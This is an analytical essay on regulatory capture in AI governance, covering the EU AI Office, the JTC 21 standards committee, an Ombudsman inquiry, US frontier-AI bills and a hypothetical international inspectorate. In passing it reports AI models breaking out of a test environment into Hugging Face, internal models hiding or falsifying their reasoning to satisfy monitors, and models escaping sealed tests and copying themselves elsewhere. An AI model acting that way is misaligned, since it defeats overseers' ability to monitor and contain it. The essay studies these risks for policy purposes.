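Reporters can question the Commission about the AI Office at its daily press briefing. On 11 September 2026, one of them asked about incidents involving OpenAI's agents. A spokesman replied that it was high time for AI companies "to get their house in order", and that the Commission could recall a model in extreme cases. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, notes that the Commission had not publicly raised the possibility of a recall over specific incidents before. But it would not say which versions of the models were available in the EU.

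The AI Office also has more specialised watchers. An Advisory Forum of companies and campaign groups hears about the Office's enforcement work. In November the forum elected one co-chair from a digital rights group and one from an AI company, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). A campaign group publishes the newsletter every two weeks, which is another form of scrutiny. Anyone can file a complaint about a suspected breach, and people who work with AI companies can use a confidential whistleblower channel.

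All this attention has not made the AI Office well informed. In July OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, from a test environment. Brando Benifei, one of the European Parliament's lead negotiators on the AI Act, complained that the EU had found out from a company blog post (高, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, 2026). The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff that month (Stan, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, 2026). It sent companies its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). Outsiders know about the requests but generally cannot read the answers, so they cannot tell how well the AI Office follows up.

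The AI Act leaves many of its details to a less prominent body called JTC 21, a joint committee on AI that two private organisations, CEN and CENELEC, formed in 2021. The Act sets general requirements for companies that sell high-risk AI systems, such as software for managing employees. These requirements cover matters such as risk management and human oversight, and the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC to turn them into technical standards. Once the Commission approves a standard and lists it in the EU's Official Journal, a company that follows it is presumed to comply with the parts of the law the standard covers.

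JTC 21 has a website, and outsiders can comment on a finished draft during a public enquiry. But it does not publish its agendas, minutes or membership, and its rules restrict working documents to participating organisations. An expert usually has to join a national standards body, which may charge a fee, before joining that body's delegation. The European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) coordinates the main publication for outsiders, the *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), which has about 500 subscribers.

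JTC 21 takes much of its material from ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, the joint AI committee of two international standards organisations. Companies can ignore SC 42's standards unless a law or a customer requires them. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Bias baked in* (2025) found that a vice-president of Huawei's research arm chaired SC 42 and that employees of Huawei, Fujitsu and NVIDIA led some of its working groups. The most recent figures Corporate Europe Observatory could find on who writes ISO standards were from 2004, when NGOs made up 3 per cent of participants. The consumer and union groups with seats at JTC 21 have no automatic right to attend SC 42.

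Nine countries and the EU founded a network of national AI safety and security institutes in 2024. Its members include the United States, Britain, Japan and Kenya. Since December 2025 it has been called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The network has no power over companies. Its members jointly test AI models and publish some of the results, and outsiders attend its meetings by invitation.

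The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has no regulatory powers. Its 40 members write a yearly report that summarises research without recommending particular policies. The General Assembly appoints them by name and they must disclose conflicts of interest, so outsiders know more about them than about the people who write Europe's technical standards. A company has less to gain from influencing the panel than from influencing a regulator, though it could still benefit from a report that played down a risk.

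Each body's visibility is hard to judge exactly, because Parizek's counts of news articles end in 2021, before the AI Office, the network or the UN panel existed. General news outlets covered the AI Office's new powers, including Euronews in *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026), as did a Chinese business newspaper. Euronews also covered JTC 21 when a campaign group published an investigation of it, but SC 42 appears mostly in the trade press and consultants' material.

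Searching the news for each body's name would give only a rough ranking by press coverage. The headlines about the recall threat and the new fines don't name the AI Office, because journalists often write "the EU" or "Brussels" instead. A search for SC 42 would miss articles that mention only the number of one of its standards, and would overstate its coverage if it counted advertisements for certification.

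### Two sets of rules under one law

The AI Act relies on both a code of practice and technical standards to fill in its details, which allows an unusually close comparison of the two. The code, which is for makers of general-purpose models, was drafted much more visibly than the standards.

| | Code of practice | Technical standards |
|---|---|---|
| AI covered | General-purpose models | High-risk systems |
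| Who wrote it | 13 experts whom the Commission appointed | Experts in JTC 21, mostly from national standards bodies |
| Names of the drafters | Public | Not published |
| Outside comments | About 1,000 participants, over several drafts | Public enquiry on a finished draft |
| Work began | September 2024 | 2021 |
| First result | July 2025 | October 2026 |

The two processes also differ in ways unrelated to publicity. Only a few companies make the most advanced general-purpose models, whereas thousands may sell high-risk systems. Both the code and the standards are voluntary, but the standards give companies more legal protection. A difference in industry influence could therefore have several causes.

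Industry had an advantage in drafting the code even though reporters were following the process. Model makers attended dedicated workshops with the experts in charge, without the other participants. In April 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two groups that investigate lobbying, published *Coded for Privileged Access*, a report on the drafting based on interviews and lobbying papers, including a confidential one by Meta. It concluded that technology companies had "enjoyed structural advantages" and had weakened the rules (Euronews, 2025). The American government had also put pressure on the Commission in a letter objecting to the code.

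This scrutiny came about ten weeks before the code was finished, early enough to influence it, but it apparently did not end the companies' special access. Two months later, Nemitz and Oueslati (2025) wrote in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* that the Commission had given a few leading American companies privileged access near the end of the drafting. According to Table.Media's *GPAI Code of Conduct* (2025), the two lobbying watchdogs also complained about conflicts of interest in the drafting to the European Ombudsman, who investigates poor administration by EU institutions.

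The Commission published the code on 10 July 2025 and describes it, in *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, as the work of independent experts in a process open to many interests. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed it. Meta refused, saying that the code created legal uncertainty and went further than the Act. Its refusal is only weak evidence that the code was not simply what the industry wanted, because a company could refuse even a mild code with little consequence. Critics thought the final text was too lenient, particularly because it made protections for human rights optional.

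Publicity therefore made the companies' influence easier to see but did not clearly reduce it. No one can know what the code would have looked like if the experts had met in secret. Companies might have asked for more, or the experts might have found it easier to refuse them without the American government watching each draft.

### Who sits on JTC 21?

To find out who was writing the standards, Corporate Europe Observatory searched LinkedIn, where many experts mention their committee work. It identified 143 people who said they took part in JTC 21 or whom colleagues described as members. Of these, 54 worked for companies and 24 for consultancies, together 55 per cent. Another 23 came from universities and think tanks, and 13 from civil society. Microsoft and IBM each had four current employees on the list.

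Kroet (2025) covered the findings in *Big tech too influential over AI standards, warns report*. The European Commission (2025) had acknowledged in written answers to Corporate Europe Observatory that most participants came from industry. It defended this as natural for technical work, and said that civil society had more experts on JTC 21 than on committees for other safety rules.

A year later, the Commission gave a different account. In its February 2026 reply to the Ombudsman, it said that civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the experts, according to a questionnaire that JTC 21 began in March 2025. The results are on an internal platform, so outsiders cannot check how many people responded or whether self-employed consultants counted as independents.

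Both counts could be roughly right. The Commission said that more than 200 experts were involved, so the 78 from companies and consultancies make up at most 39 per cent. Industry has a majority only if enough of the experts missing from LinkedIn also work for it. Corporate Europe Observatory saw no reason to expect bias in the LinkedIn sample, but people who sell AI services may have more reason to advertise their committee work than civil servants do.

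A headcount also doesn't show how the committee makes decisions. Campaign groups can speak in the working groups, but national delegations cast the votes. A multinational with offices in several countries can join several national bodies, while a small company usually joins one. Corporate Europe Observatory found that Microsoft employees regularly led at least three national delegations, although delegation leaders must present their national body's agreed position. The British committee that prepares such positions had 89 members, two of them from civil society.

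One expert, who asked not to be named, described people from seven countries who voiced very similar opinions and turned out to have the same line manager. Such a story is hard to verify because the committee does not disclose experts' employers. Even the Commission's officials cannot look up this information on JTC 21's platform, which shows only the national body that appointed each expert. The officials can attend meetings and warn that a draft conflicts with the AI Act, but they may not know which company benefits from an argument.

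Corporate Europe Observatory presents the confidentiality rule as a general ban on revealing who takes part. The full wording, which the Commission quotes, only forbids participants from identifying one another without consent when they use information that is not in the official minutes. But since the minutes are also unpublished, the narrower wording makes little practical difference to a reporter.

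### A standard that industry did not get

The clearest test of industry's influence concerns quality management, the procedures a company uses to check its own work. SC 42 had already produced a standard on managing AI, ISO/IEC 42001, edited by a Microsoft employee who was also JTC 21's editor for quality management. According to an expert who worked on both committees, large technology companies pushed hard for JTC 21 to adopt the standard. They had a legitimate reason, since one worldwide standard is cheaper to follow than several.

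The main problem was the meaning of "risk". The AI Act addresses risks to people's health, safety and rights, while ISO/IEC 42001 addresses risks to the organisation using the standard. The expert warned that a company using the international definition could weigh harm to people's rights against its own profit. The expert said nobody had challenged this at SC 42 until JTC 21 considered using the definition to implement a law.

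The Commission judged ISO/IEC 42001 unsuitable, and JTC 21 went through the text line by line to decide what to keep. The dispute delayed the work by more than a year. The final standard, EN 18286, became the first harmonised standard under the AI Act when the Commission listed it in October 2026, according to *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (Ingenieros.es, 2026).

Industry lost an important argument in a committee where it was strong. The Commission's power to reject the result probably mattered more than publicity, since experts raised the objection in a closed process. In February 2025 about a dozen officials reviewed all of JTC 21's drafts against the Commission's criteria and found several problems. A supervisor that can refuse a bad standard can evidently restrain a little-known committee even when few journalists are watching.

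However, the delay may have suited some companies. Several people told Corporate Europe Observatory that large firms might be slowing JTC 21 down to keep more of the work at the international level. This is an allegation about motive, and writing standards for fundamental rights is difficult enough to cause delays even if no company is stalling. The EU has since postponed the requirements for most high-risk systems until December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type.

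### What changed after the investigation

Corporate Europe Observatory asked the Commission for the affiliations of JTC 21's experts and the minutes of one working group. The Commission replied in August 2025 that the department responsible for AI held no such documents. By then the Observatory had also complained to the Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, who opened an inquiry in September.

The EU's highest court has ruled that the public has a right to see harmonised standards because they are part of EU law. The Commission argued to Anjinho that this right does not cover drafts and minutes, because they have no legal effect, and that releasing them would harm CEN and CENELEC's commercial interests. Anjinho pointed out in an April 2026 letter that the court had not decided whether the public interest might also justify disclosing agendas, minutes and lists of participants.

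The Commission also rejected applying the rules for its own expert groups, whose members must declare that they have no conflict of interest. It said such a rule would exclude AI companies and deprive the committee of their expertise. This is a good reason not to ban experts with a financial stake, but it does not explain why they should not disclose their employers. On disclosure, the Commission said only that someone would have to assess the effect on CEN and CENELEC's business model.

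Anjinho closed the inquiry on 25 November 2026, sixteen months after the complaint. In *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), she found no maladministration. She concluded that the Commission had taken concrete steps to hold the standards bodies accountable, had reviewed the substance of their work and was trying to involve civil society more in it. But she encouraged the Commission to press for more transparent procedures and made several suggestions, which her office announced in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

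The Ombudsman's suggestions are not binding, and they came a month after the first standard took effect. The investigation did produce a detailed public account of how JTC 21 works, including the Commission's admission that it had no official figures on whom the experts represent. JTC 21 began its questionnaire on diversity two months after the report appeared. Publicity may have prompted it, but the task group responsible had been working on inclusiveness since January 2023.

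Karen Yeung and a co-author, Shaw, argue that the Commission itself should write the specifications for politically contested digital products, according to the University of Birmingham's *European technical standard-setting process open to influence by industry players, experts warn*. The Commission is more prominent and more clearly responsible to the public. The industry would still lobby it, as it lobbied the people who wrote the code. In October 2026 the Commission proposed clarifying when it can use such specifications as a fallback, though mainly to speed up standard-setting, which takes about six years on average, according to The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026).

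### A count of capture in the news

Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, looked for industry influence on AI regulation more broadly. They listed 27 mechanisms of capture, such as lobbying, private meetings, exaggerating what AI can do and hiring former officials. They then counted 249 instances of these mechanisms in 100 news articles.

The researchers randomly selected the first 25 articles from 100 they had collected while discussing capture in a private forum. Because this set was likely to reflect their interests, they gathered the other 75 more systematically. They searched Google News for articles on AI policy around three international AI summits and the final negotiations over the AI Act. The search returned 24,629 results. They kept only those from Reuters, which an analysis of news sites had rated the most reliable, then filtered the headlines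 and sampled from what was left.

The two sets gave very different results:

| | Researchers' own collection | Reuters sample |
|---|---|---|
| Articles | 25 | 75 |
| Instances of a mechanism | 79 | 170 |
| Instances per article | 3.2 | 2.3 |
| Articles that mention lobbying | 40% | 3% |
| Articles that mention officials changing sides | 24% | 5% |

Reuters may have had less to report about lobbying during a summit than an investigative reporter would after months of work. But the contrast shows that the choice of articles strongly affects how often each mechanism seems to occur.

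Two people separately read all 100 articles. They chose exactly the same mechanisms for 21 articles and had none in common for 35. They then discussed their disagreements and dropped any mechanism they could not agree on. This makes the final list more careful, but another pair of readers might well have produced a different one.

Most of the mechanisms, such as complaining about unfair rules or exaggerating a product, would not meet Carpenter and Moss's test for capture. Birhane and colleagues say they did not measure how much capture occurs or whether the mechanisms affect regulation. Their figures describe what Reuters reported about companies' behaviour and are useful for studying tactics and arguments. The most common argument, that regulation stifles innovation, appeared in 16 per cent of the articles.

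The count cannot include capture that no journalist reported, which is also why scandals are a poor guide to how often regulators are captured. The method probably leaves out obscure committees even when journalists do report on them. An article entered the Reuters sample only if its headline contained a word such as "OpenAI", "summit", "regulation" or "rule". The word "standard" was not on the list, so a report headed "Tech firms dominate AI standards committee" would have been excluded. Searching around summits also favours the weeks when reporters are watching politicians. The study therefore cannot show whether the AI Office is more or less captured than JTC 21.

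Reporters who cover AI may also defer to industry, as Culpepper found reporters did when covering company takeovers. Birhane and colleagues cite an analysis of the *New York Times*'s AI coverage in which 67 per cent of quotations came from representatives of technology companies and 6 per cent from civil society. Another analysis, of 1,000 articles, found that none of the 25 most quoted people and organisations came from civil society.

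### Who pays the watchdogs?

Foundations pay for much of the independent scrutiny of AI regulation. The AI Accountability Lab in Dublin, where Birhane works, lists as supporters the MacArthur Foundation, the Omidyar Group's AI Collaborative, Luminate, the European AI & Society Fund and the Bestseller Foundation. Some of this money came from the technology industry, since Pierre Omidyar, who set up the Omidyar Group and Luminate, made his fortune by founding eBay. Taking foundation money is different from taking money from a company the lab investigates, but a foundation's priorities can still influence which subjects get attention.

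The Commission funds some of the watchdogs inside JTC 21 through grants to four organisations that represent consumers, workers, environmental groups and small businesses in European standard-setting. The grants total about €4.2 million a year on average and have to cover work on standards for everything from toys to machinery. The trade unions' share is €366,000. The money lets these groups follow meetings they could not otherwise afford, but it may make them more reluctant to criticise the Commission than to criticise industry.

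Some organisations that scrutinise AI policy accept industry money. The Center for Democracy and Technology, whose European branch supplied one of the Advisory Forum's co-chairs, has long taken donations from large technology companies as well as foundations. The Future of Life Institute, which publishes the AI Act newsletter, received $10 million from Elon Musk in 2015. Musk later founded xAI, whose models the AI Office now supervises. The institute's largest donation came from Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum. These donations don't prove that a donor influenced what either organisation published, and both have called for stronger rules than many AI companies wanted.

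Academic research has closer ties to the industry. Birhane and colleagues point out that AI companies fund doctoral students, employ professors part-time and control much of the computing power and data that researchers need. Large technology companies also sponsor the main conferences on the harms of algorithms, including the one where *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* appeared. A researcher who depends on a company for access to a model may hesitate to embarrass it, even if the company gives them no money.

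Disclosure makes financial ties easier to judge. Readers of Birhane and colleagues' study can find the lab's funders in the acknowledgements and decide whether they matter, but consultants at JTC 21 do not have to publicly disclose which clients pay them to attend.

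## Would a single international AI agency be watched well enough to resist capture?

Ball (2025) notes in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* that the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman, and others have called for some kind of global oversight of advanced AI. Suppose governments agree and create an agency to inspect frontier developers, the few companies that build the most advanced models. The agency tests each new model and can forbid a company to use one that fails.

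People would almost certainly notice such an agency at first. In September 2026, fear of AI brought Republicans and Democrats into unusual agreement, according to *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026), and Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal pressed for a vote on their AI bill. But this attention did not quickly lead to legislation. Two days later, none of the eleven AI bills that had cleared committee over the summer had reached the House floor, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026).

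Public attention to an AI agency might also fade. The International Atomic Energy Agency does a similar job for a technology that once frightened people at least as much, yet Parizek found little news coverage of the agency. An AI agency would probably attract wide attention only after serious incidents, so a developer that wants a favour could wait until fewer people are watching.

### Evidence that outsiders can't see

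A consumer association can't buy and test an unreleased AI model as it can a car seat, because the model exists only on the developer's computers. For *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside the two companies. They said both companies have models far more powerful than any they have released, and that these have been difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in internal tests. The sources are anonymous, but the companies do not deny the account in the statements Mills quotes.

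Staff are also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. The agency's most important decisions might then concern models that no reporter, academic or customer has used. In a letter to Senate leaders that September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and other campaign groups complained that neither the public nor lawmakers had meaningful insight into what unreleased models could do.

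The agency would have good reasons to keep some of its evidence secret. Competitors could learn from detailed test results how a developer trained its model. A report on how a model helped to plan a cyberattack might help somebody carry one out. If developers know exactly what a test contains, they can train a model to pass it without making it any safer. Because these reasons are good, an official who has done a company a favour could also cite them to conceal it.

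Even people with full access would find the evidence hard to judge. According to Mills, researchers say that the most advanced internal models sometimes hide their reasoning, or write a false account of it to satisfy whoever is monitoring them. An inspector could therefore misjudge a model because the company withheld something, the model's account of its reasoning was incomplete or false, or the science is immature. If the agency approved a dangerous model, outsiders would struggle to tell capture from an honest mistake.

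Punishing a captured agency would depend on its member governments. The United States and China lead the development of AI, so the governments with the most power over the agency would also be the ones whose companies gain from its leniency. Each would want to catch the agency favouring the other's developers, but this helps only if both stay members and can see the test results. Both may be unwilling to let the other's experts into their laboratories.

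Correction could also come too late. The European Ombudsman took sixteen months to handle the complaint about JTC 21, the committee that writes Europe's AI standards. If an AI agency wrongly approves a model and the model copies itself onto computers outside the company, reversing the approval sixteen months later won't remove those copies.

An example with invented numbers shows why making the agency's actions easier to see could help more than making the agency better known. Suppose outsiders notice the agency 90 per cent of the time, can see what it does 30 per cent of the time, judge it correctly 50 per cent and get it punished 50 per cent, and the agency then corrects itself 70 per cent of the time, where each figure assumes the earlier steps have happened. The agency would then correct about 5 per cent of its captured decisions. If everyone knew about the agency, the figure would still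 be about 5 per cent, but doubling the chance that outsiders can see what it does would raise it to about 9 per cent.

### Which kinds of influence leave a trace?

How much outsiders could see would also depend on how companies tried to influence the agency. Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, held 17 interviews in January and February 2024 to ask experts which channels of influence mattered most in American AI policy. The experts were congressional staff, academics, and people at think tanks, advocacy groups and a foundation. They were not chosen at random, and nobody who worked for a company developing general-purpose models was approached. Most of the experts did not think that industry had captured American AI policy, though many worried about how much influence it had.

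Wei and colleagues did not sort the channels by visibility, but their descriptions suggest what a watchdog could hope to find:

| Channel | Interviews that raised it (of 17) | Likely trace |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting: steering which problems and remedies officials consider | 15 | Speeches and papers, but rarely who first gave an official the idea |
| Advocacy, such as lobbying and private meetings | 13 | Lobbying registers and some lists of meetings |
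| Academic capture: funding or promoting sympathetic researchers | 10 | Funding statements |
| Information management: withholding or selecting facts | 9 | Very little, unless somebody leaks |
| Status: deference to technical experts and famous executives | 7 | Almost none |
| Donations and gifts | 4 | Campaign finance records, but not small favours |

Staff moves can also be traced, since people rarely hide where they work. Two experts independently mentioned Cédric O, a former senior French official who co-founded the AI company Mistral and then lobbied for a provision in the EU's AI Act that would have exempted Mistral from some requirements. The experts disagreed about how much such moves have mattered in AI policy so far.

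The numbers are counts of interviews, so they don't measure how much each channel changed policy. They may understate the hidden channels, because an expert can't describe influence that nobody noticed. A public record may also go unread. Lobbying, for example, rarely came up in the Reuters articles that Birhane and colleagues sampled.

A register of lobbyists would not record some of the ways a developer might influence an international inspectorate. The developer might set the agenda by suggesting the test that inspectors later rely on, or manage information by leaving out the runs in which the model behaved worst.

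### The bill that leaked

When Wei and colleagues interviewed experts, no American, British or EU authority was yet enforcing rules for general-purpose AI, and some of the experts' answers already look dated. Only one expert mentioned deliberate delay, which concerned standards bodies, and several people have since made that allegation about JTC 21. None thought that companies were trying to change which public bodies hold power over AI, for example through a weak federal law that overrides state laws.

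In October 2026 *Politico* published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. According to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026), the bill would have overridden some state laws on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. The Commerce Department could have blocked a model only by persuading a federal court that the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. No other agency could have suspended a model.

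AI safety campaigners were furious. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) argued that the draft was much weaker than a bill already before Congress and might make dangerous models harder to stop than they already were. Four days after the leak, Anthropic had told lawmakers it would rewrite the part on state laws, whose wording it called "not precise enough".

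The episode doesn't show capture, since Congress had not adopted the draft. Anthropic's general aims were not secret. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) cites a spokesperson who said the company had been advocating these proposals to lawmakers since June. But legislators saw the exact wording before the public did, and critics got some of it changed within days of reading it. Publicity can evidently counter agenda-setting, at least when a company cares about its reputation for safety. It worked here because somebody leaked the text, and an agency can't rely on leaks.

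### Private regulators that compete

Ball thinks a central AI regulator is a mistake even within one country. Regulators tend to defer to the companies they oversee because they usually know less, and this can happen through ordinary contact, without corruption. He is at least as worried about lobbying by other industries. Lawyers, doctors, teachers and media companies all stand to lose from AI, and a central regulator would be a "legal chokepoint" where any of them could lobby for restrictions, such as a rule that a licensed professional must check an AI's work. The usual objection that a single body is a single target therefore applies to lobbyists from outside the AI industry too. Ball thinks legislatures should settle such conflicts openly.

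He also points out that a government regulator has no competitors to push it to improve. Governments adopt new technology slowly and often underfund their agencies. The American bureau that enforces export controls on AI chips had support from both parties but too little money and outdated computer systems. He sees no way to create an international regulator while the United States and China are rivals, and he doubts that one could police AI without surveilling how people everywhere use it.

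His alternative is a government commission that licenses several private regulators. A developer could choose one, follow its standards and submit to a yearly audit. In return, people harmed by a customer's misuse of its model could not sue the developer for damages unless the developer had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. To discourage developers from picking the most lenient regulator, the commission could revoke a negligent regulator's licence, and every developer that regulator had certified would lose its legal protection. A careful company would therefore avoid sharing a regulator with a careless one.

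The threat of revoking a licence is less convincing if one private regulator certifies most of the industry, because revocation would expose all those companies to lawsuits at once. The commission might hesitate, much as governments hesitate to let a large bank fail. The commission would also be a central body worth capturing, and probably less famous than the regulators it licensed. Stanciuc reports that Charlie Bullock, of the legal think tank LawAI, criticised Anthropic's draft, warning that auditors without licences would compete to offer the least demanding checks at the lowest price. Ball's plan requires licences, so the warning applies to it only if the commission is slow to notice that standards are slipping.

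The best reply to the chokepoint argument is to give the central body a narrow job. A lawyers' association has little to gain from lobbying an agency that tests only whether models escape control or help people build weapons. Ball recommends narrow powers for his own commission for much the same reason, and a public inspectorate could have similar limits. Inspectors would still depend on what developers tell them. Ball expects this to be less of a problem for private regulators, because they could hire specialists and use new technology more freely, but he accepts that they would still face it.

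### One request, four designs

Suppose a developer wants to use a new model inside the company. Under the rules, inspectors run the model 1,000 times in a sealed test environment and allow at most one escape. This model escapes four times. The developer asks for a limit of five, arguing that the test environment has flaws that no real system would have. It may be right, so the request alone doesn't prove attempted capture.

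The change is larger than it sounds. A model that averages escapes in 0.4 per cent of runs has a 9 per cent chance of passing if the limit is one escape, and a 79 per cent chance if the limit is five. A statistician could work this out in minutes, but only if the agency published both limits and the number of runs.

| Design | What the developer would probably do | What outsiders would notice |
|---|---|---|
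| Watched central body | Argue its case, expecting outside experts to read the decision | The new limit, and whether the reasons hold up |
| Obscure central body | Persuade a small technical group to "recalibrate" the test | Perhaps nothing until an accident |
| Watched network | Approach the most willing national agency | One agency passing a model that the others would fail |
| Unwatched network | Do the same, or lobby the agencies' joint working group | Perhaps nothing, and later no agency clearly to blame |

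How well a network resists the request also depends on how many of its members have to agree. Suppose the developer's argument is bad. A watched agency accepts it 10 per cent of the time and an unwatched one 40 per cent, and the network consists of five agencies that decide independently. The chance that the developer gets its way is then:

| | Watched | Unwatched |
|---|---|---|
| One central body | 10% | 40% |
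| Network, any one approval is enough | 41% | 92% |
| Network, all five must approve | 0.001% | 1% |

A well-watched network in which any member can say yes is about as weak as an obscure central body, while an unwatched network that needs unanimity is much stronger than a famous central body. Real agencies would be less independent than this assumes, because they would share information and hear the same argument from the same company. If they always reached the same decision, each network would do exactly as well as a single body. Unanimity also blocks good changes. If the test were flawed and each agency recognised this 80 per cent of the time, all five would agree to fix it only about a third of the time.

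Each country can decide for itself about a product on sale, but a model that might escape could reach computers anywhere. One permissive country is enough to put the others at risk, just as one lenient ship registry put other countries' coasts at risk. A network that leaves decisions about such models to each country therefore belongs in the second row of the table, however closely people watch it. This is a strong argument for a central body, and it does not depend on publicity.

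### Remedies and what they cost

The agency would help outsiders see what it does by publishing the old and new limits, its reasons and any inspector's dissent whenever it changed a test. Inspectors might then write their dissents with the public in mind, and developers might learn too much about the test. To limit what developers learn, the agency could publish its reasons at once but keep the test questions secret until it replaced them.

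A register of lobbyists' meetings costs little. It should start before drafting begins, because one expert in Wei and colleagues' study thought this stage might matter most. But another expected disclosing these meetings to help only slightly, and most doubted that transparency would be enough. Companies can avoid the register by holding conversations at conference dinners instead of in offices.

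Outside reviewers who are cleared to see secret evidence but work for neither the agency nor the developer would help with judgement. Senator Adam Schiff called independent monitors inside AI companies one of the most promising suggestions he had heard (Schiff, 2026, *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*). The White House has since given frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire external safety auditors, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

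The public would have to largely trust such reviewers, because the reviewers could not show anyone the evidence. Many people with the right skills have also worked for AI companies. Ball suggests making the staff of his private regulators sell their shares, keeping recent industry employees off the boards, and capping the proportion of staff with industry experience. Applied to reviewers, each rule would increase independence but leave fewer people to choose from. A reviewer whom the developer picks and pays also has a reason to please it. The agency could instead assign reviewers and pay them from a levy on all developers, but a developer would then have to show its secrets to somebody it did not choose.

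**Protected whistleblowers** can reveal information that registers don't record. The employees who spoke to Mills did so anonymously, and reporters could not inspect the models they described. A secure channel to the cleared reviewers would let those reviewers check such claims. Some claims would be mistaken or malicious, and investigating them would take up the reviewers' time. The agency's own staff would also need protection. Some of the World Bank employees who knew about the altered rankings could have lost their right to live in the United States, so an international agency would need its host country to promise that staff who report wrongdoing can stay.

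**Funded public advocates** would argue the public's side in each case, and would have to keep doing so in quiet months when reporters are covering other stories. They would cost money and slow decisions down. An advocate who depended on member governments for an annual budget might avoid offending them, and one who worked beside the inspectors for a decade might come to think like them. Fixed terms and a guaranteed budget would help but also make a bad advocate harder to remove.

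Public scrutiny matters little if nobody can overturn the agency's decisions. An independent panel could review every request to loosen a test, while tighter tests took effect immediately. This would partly offset the pressure towards leniency created by companies' one-sided complaints. However, a developer with a good case for loosening a test would have to wait, and companies would have a second body to try to capture. Wei and colleagues' suggestions include independent review, watchdogs and public advocates, but they call their discussion of remedies preliminary.

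### A minimum standard with stricter states

Capture is also less rewarding if other regulators can stay strict. By early December 2026, members of the US Congress had put forward three major proposals for regulating frontier AI, none of which had become law. Hashim and colleagues explain that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

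| Proposal | Who would test models | Main power or limit |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside the companies | Binding standards, and possible limits on how fast capabilities grow |
| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | Approval required before release |
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Independent organisations | No binding federal safety standards |

In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), Congresswoman Sara Jacobs calls the SAFE AI Act "a floor – not a ceiling". Suppose the developer in the example persuaded the federal regulator to allow five escapes, but California had its own limit of one. The developer would still have to meet California's limit to operate there. Persuading California alone wouldn't help either if the federal limit stayed at one. The developer would have to persuade both, and if only one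 gave way, reporters would have an obvious reason to ask why.

The arrangement has weaknesses. Few states could afford to test frontier models themselves, so many might rely on the federal results. The revised FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal minimum for states to build on. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would not take effect for 18 months, although emergency powers to halt a model would take effect almost immediately.

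Only months earlier, Congress was moving in the opposite direction. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan proposed a draft that would have overridden state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The original FRONTIER Act, in July, was meant to set uniform national standards and avoid differing state rules, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Alarm over that summer's AI incidents may have changed legislators' minds. But Obernolte, a Republican, has not formally joined Trahan's revised bill, and Democrats were about to take control of Congress, so party politics could explain much of the shift.

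A treaty could copy this design by having the international agency set a minimum and letting countries go further. That would work well for models on sale, since a strict country could keep a risky one off its market, but much less well for models that a company uses only internally. A strict country has no authority over a laboratory abroad, so the agency's minimum would be that country's main protection, and developers would still have a strong incentive to try to weaken it. The SAFE AI Act would have evaluators test models before internal use as well as before release. An international agency would need the same access, including to internal models, which outsiders are least able to check.
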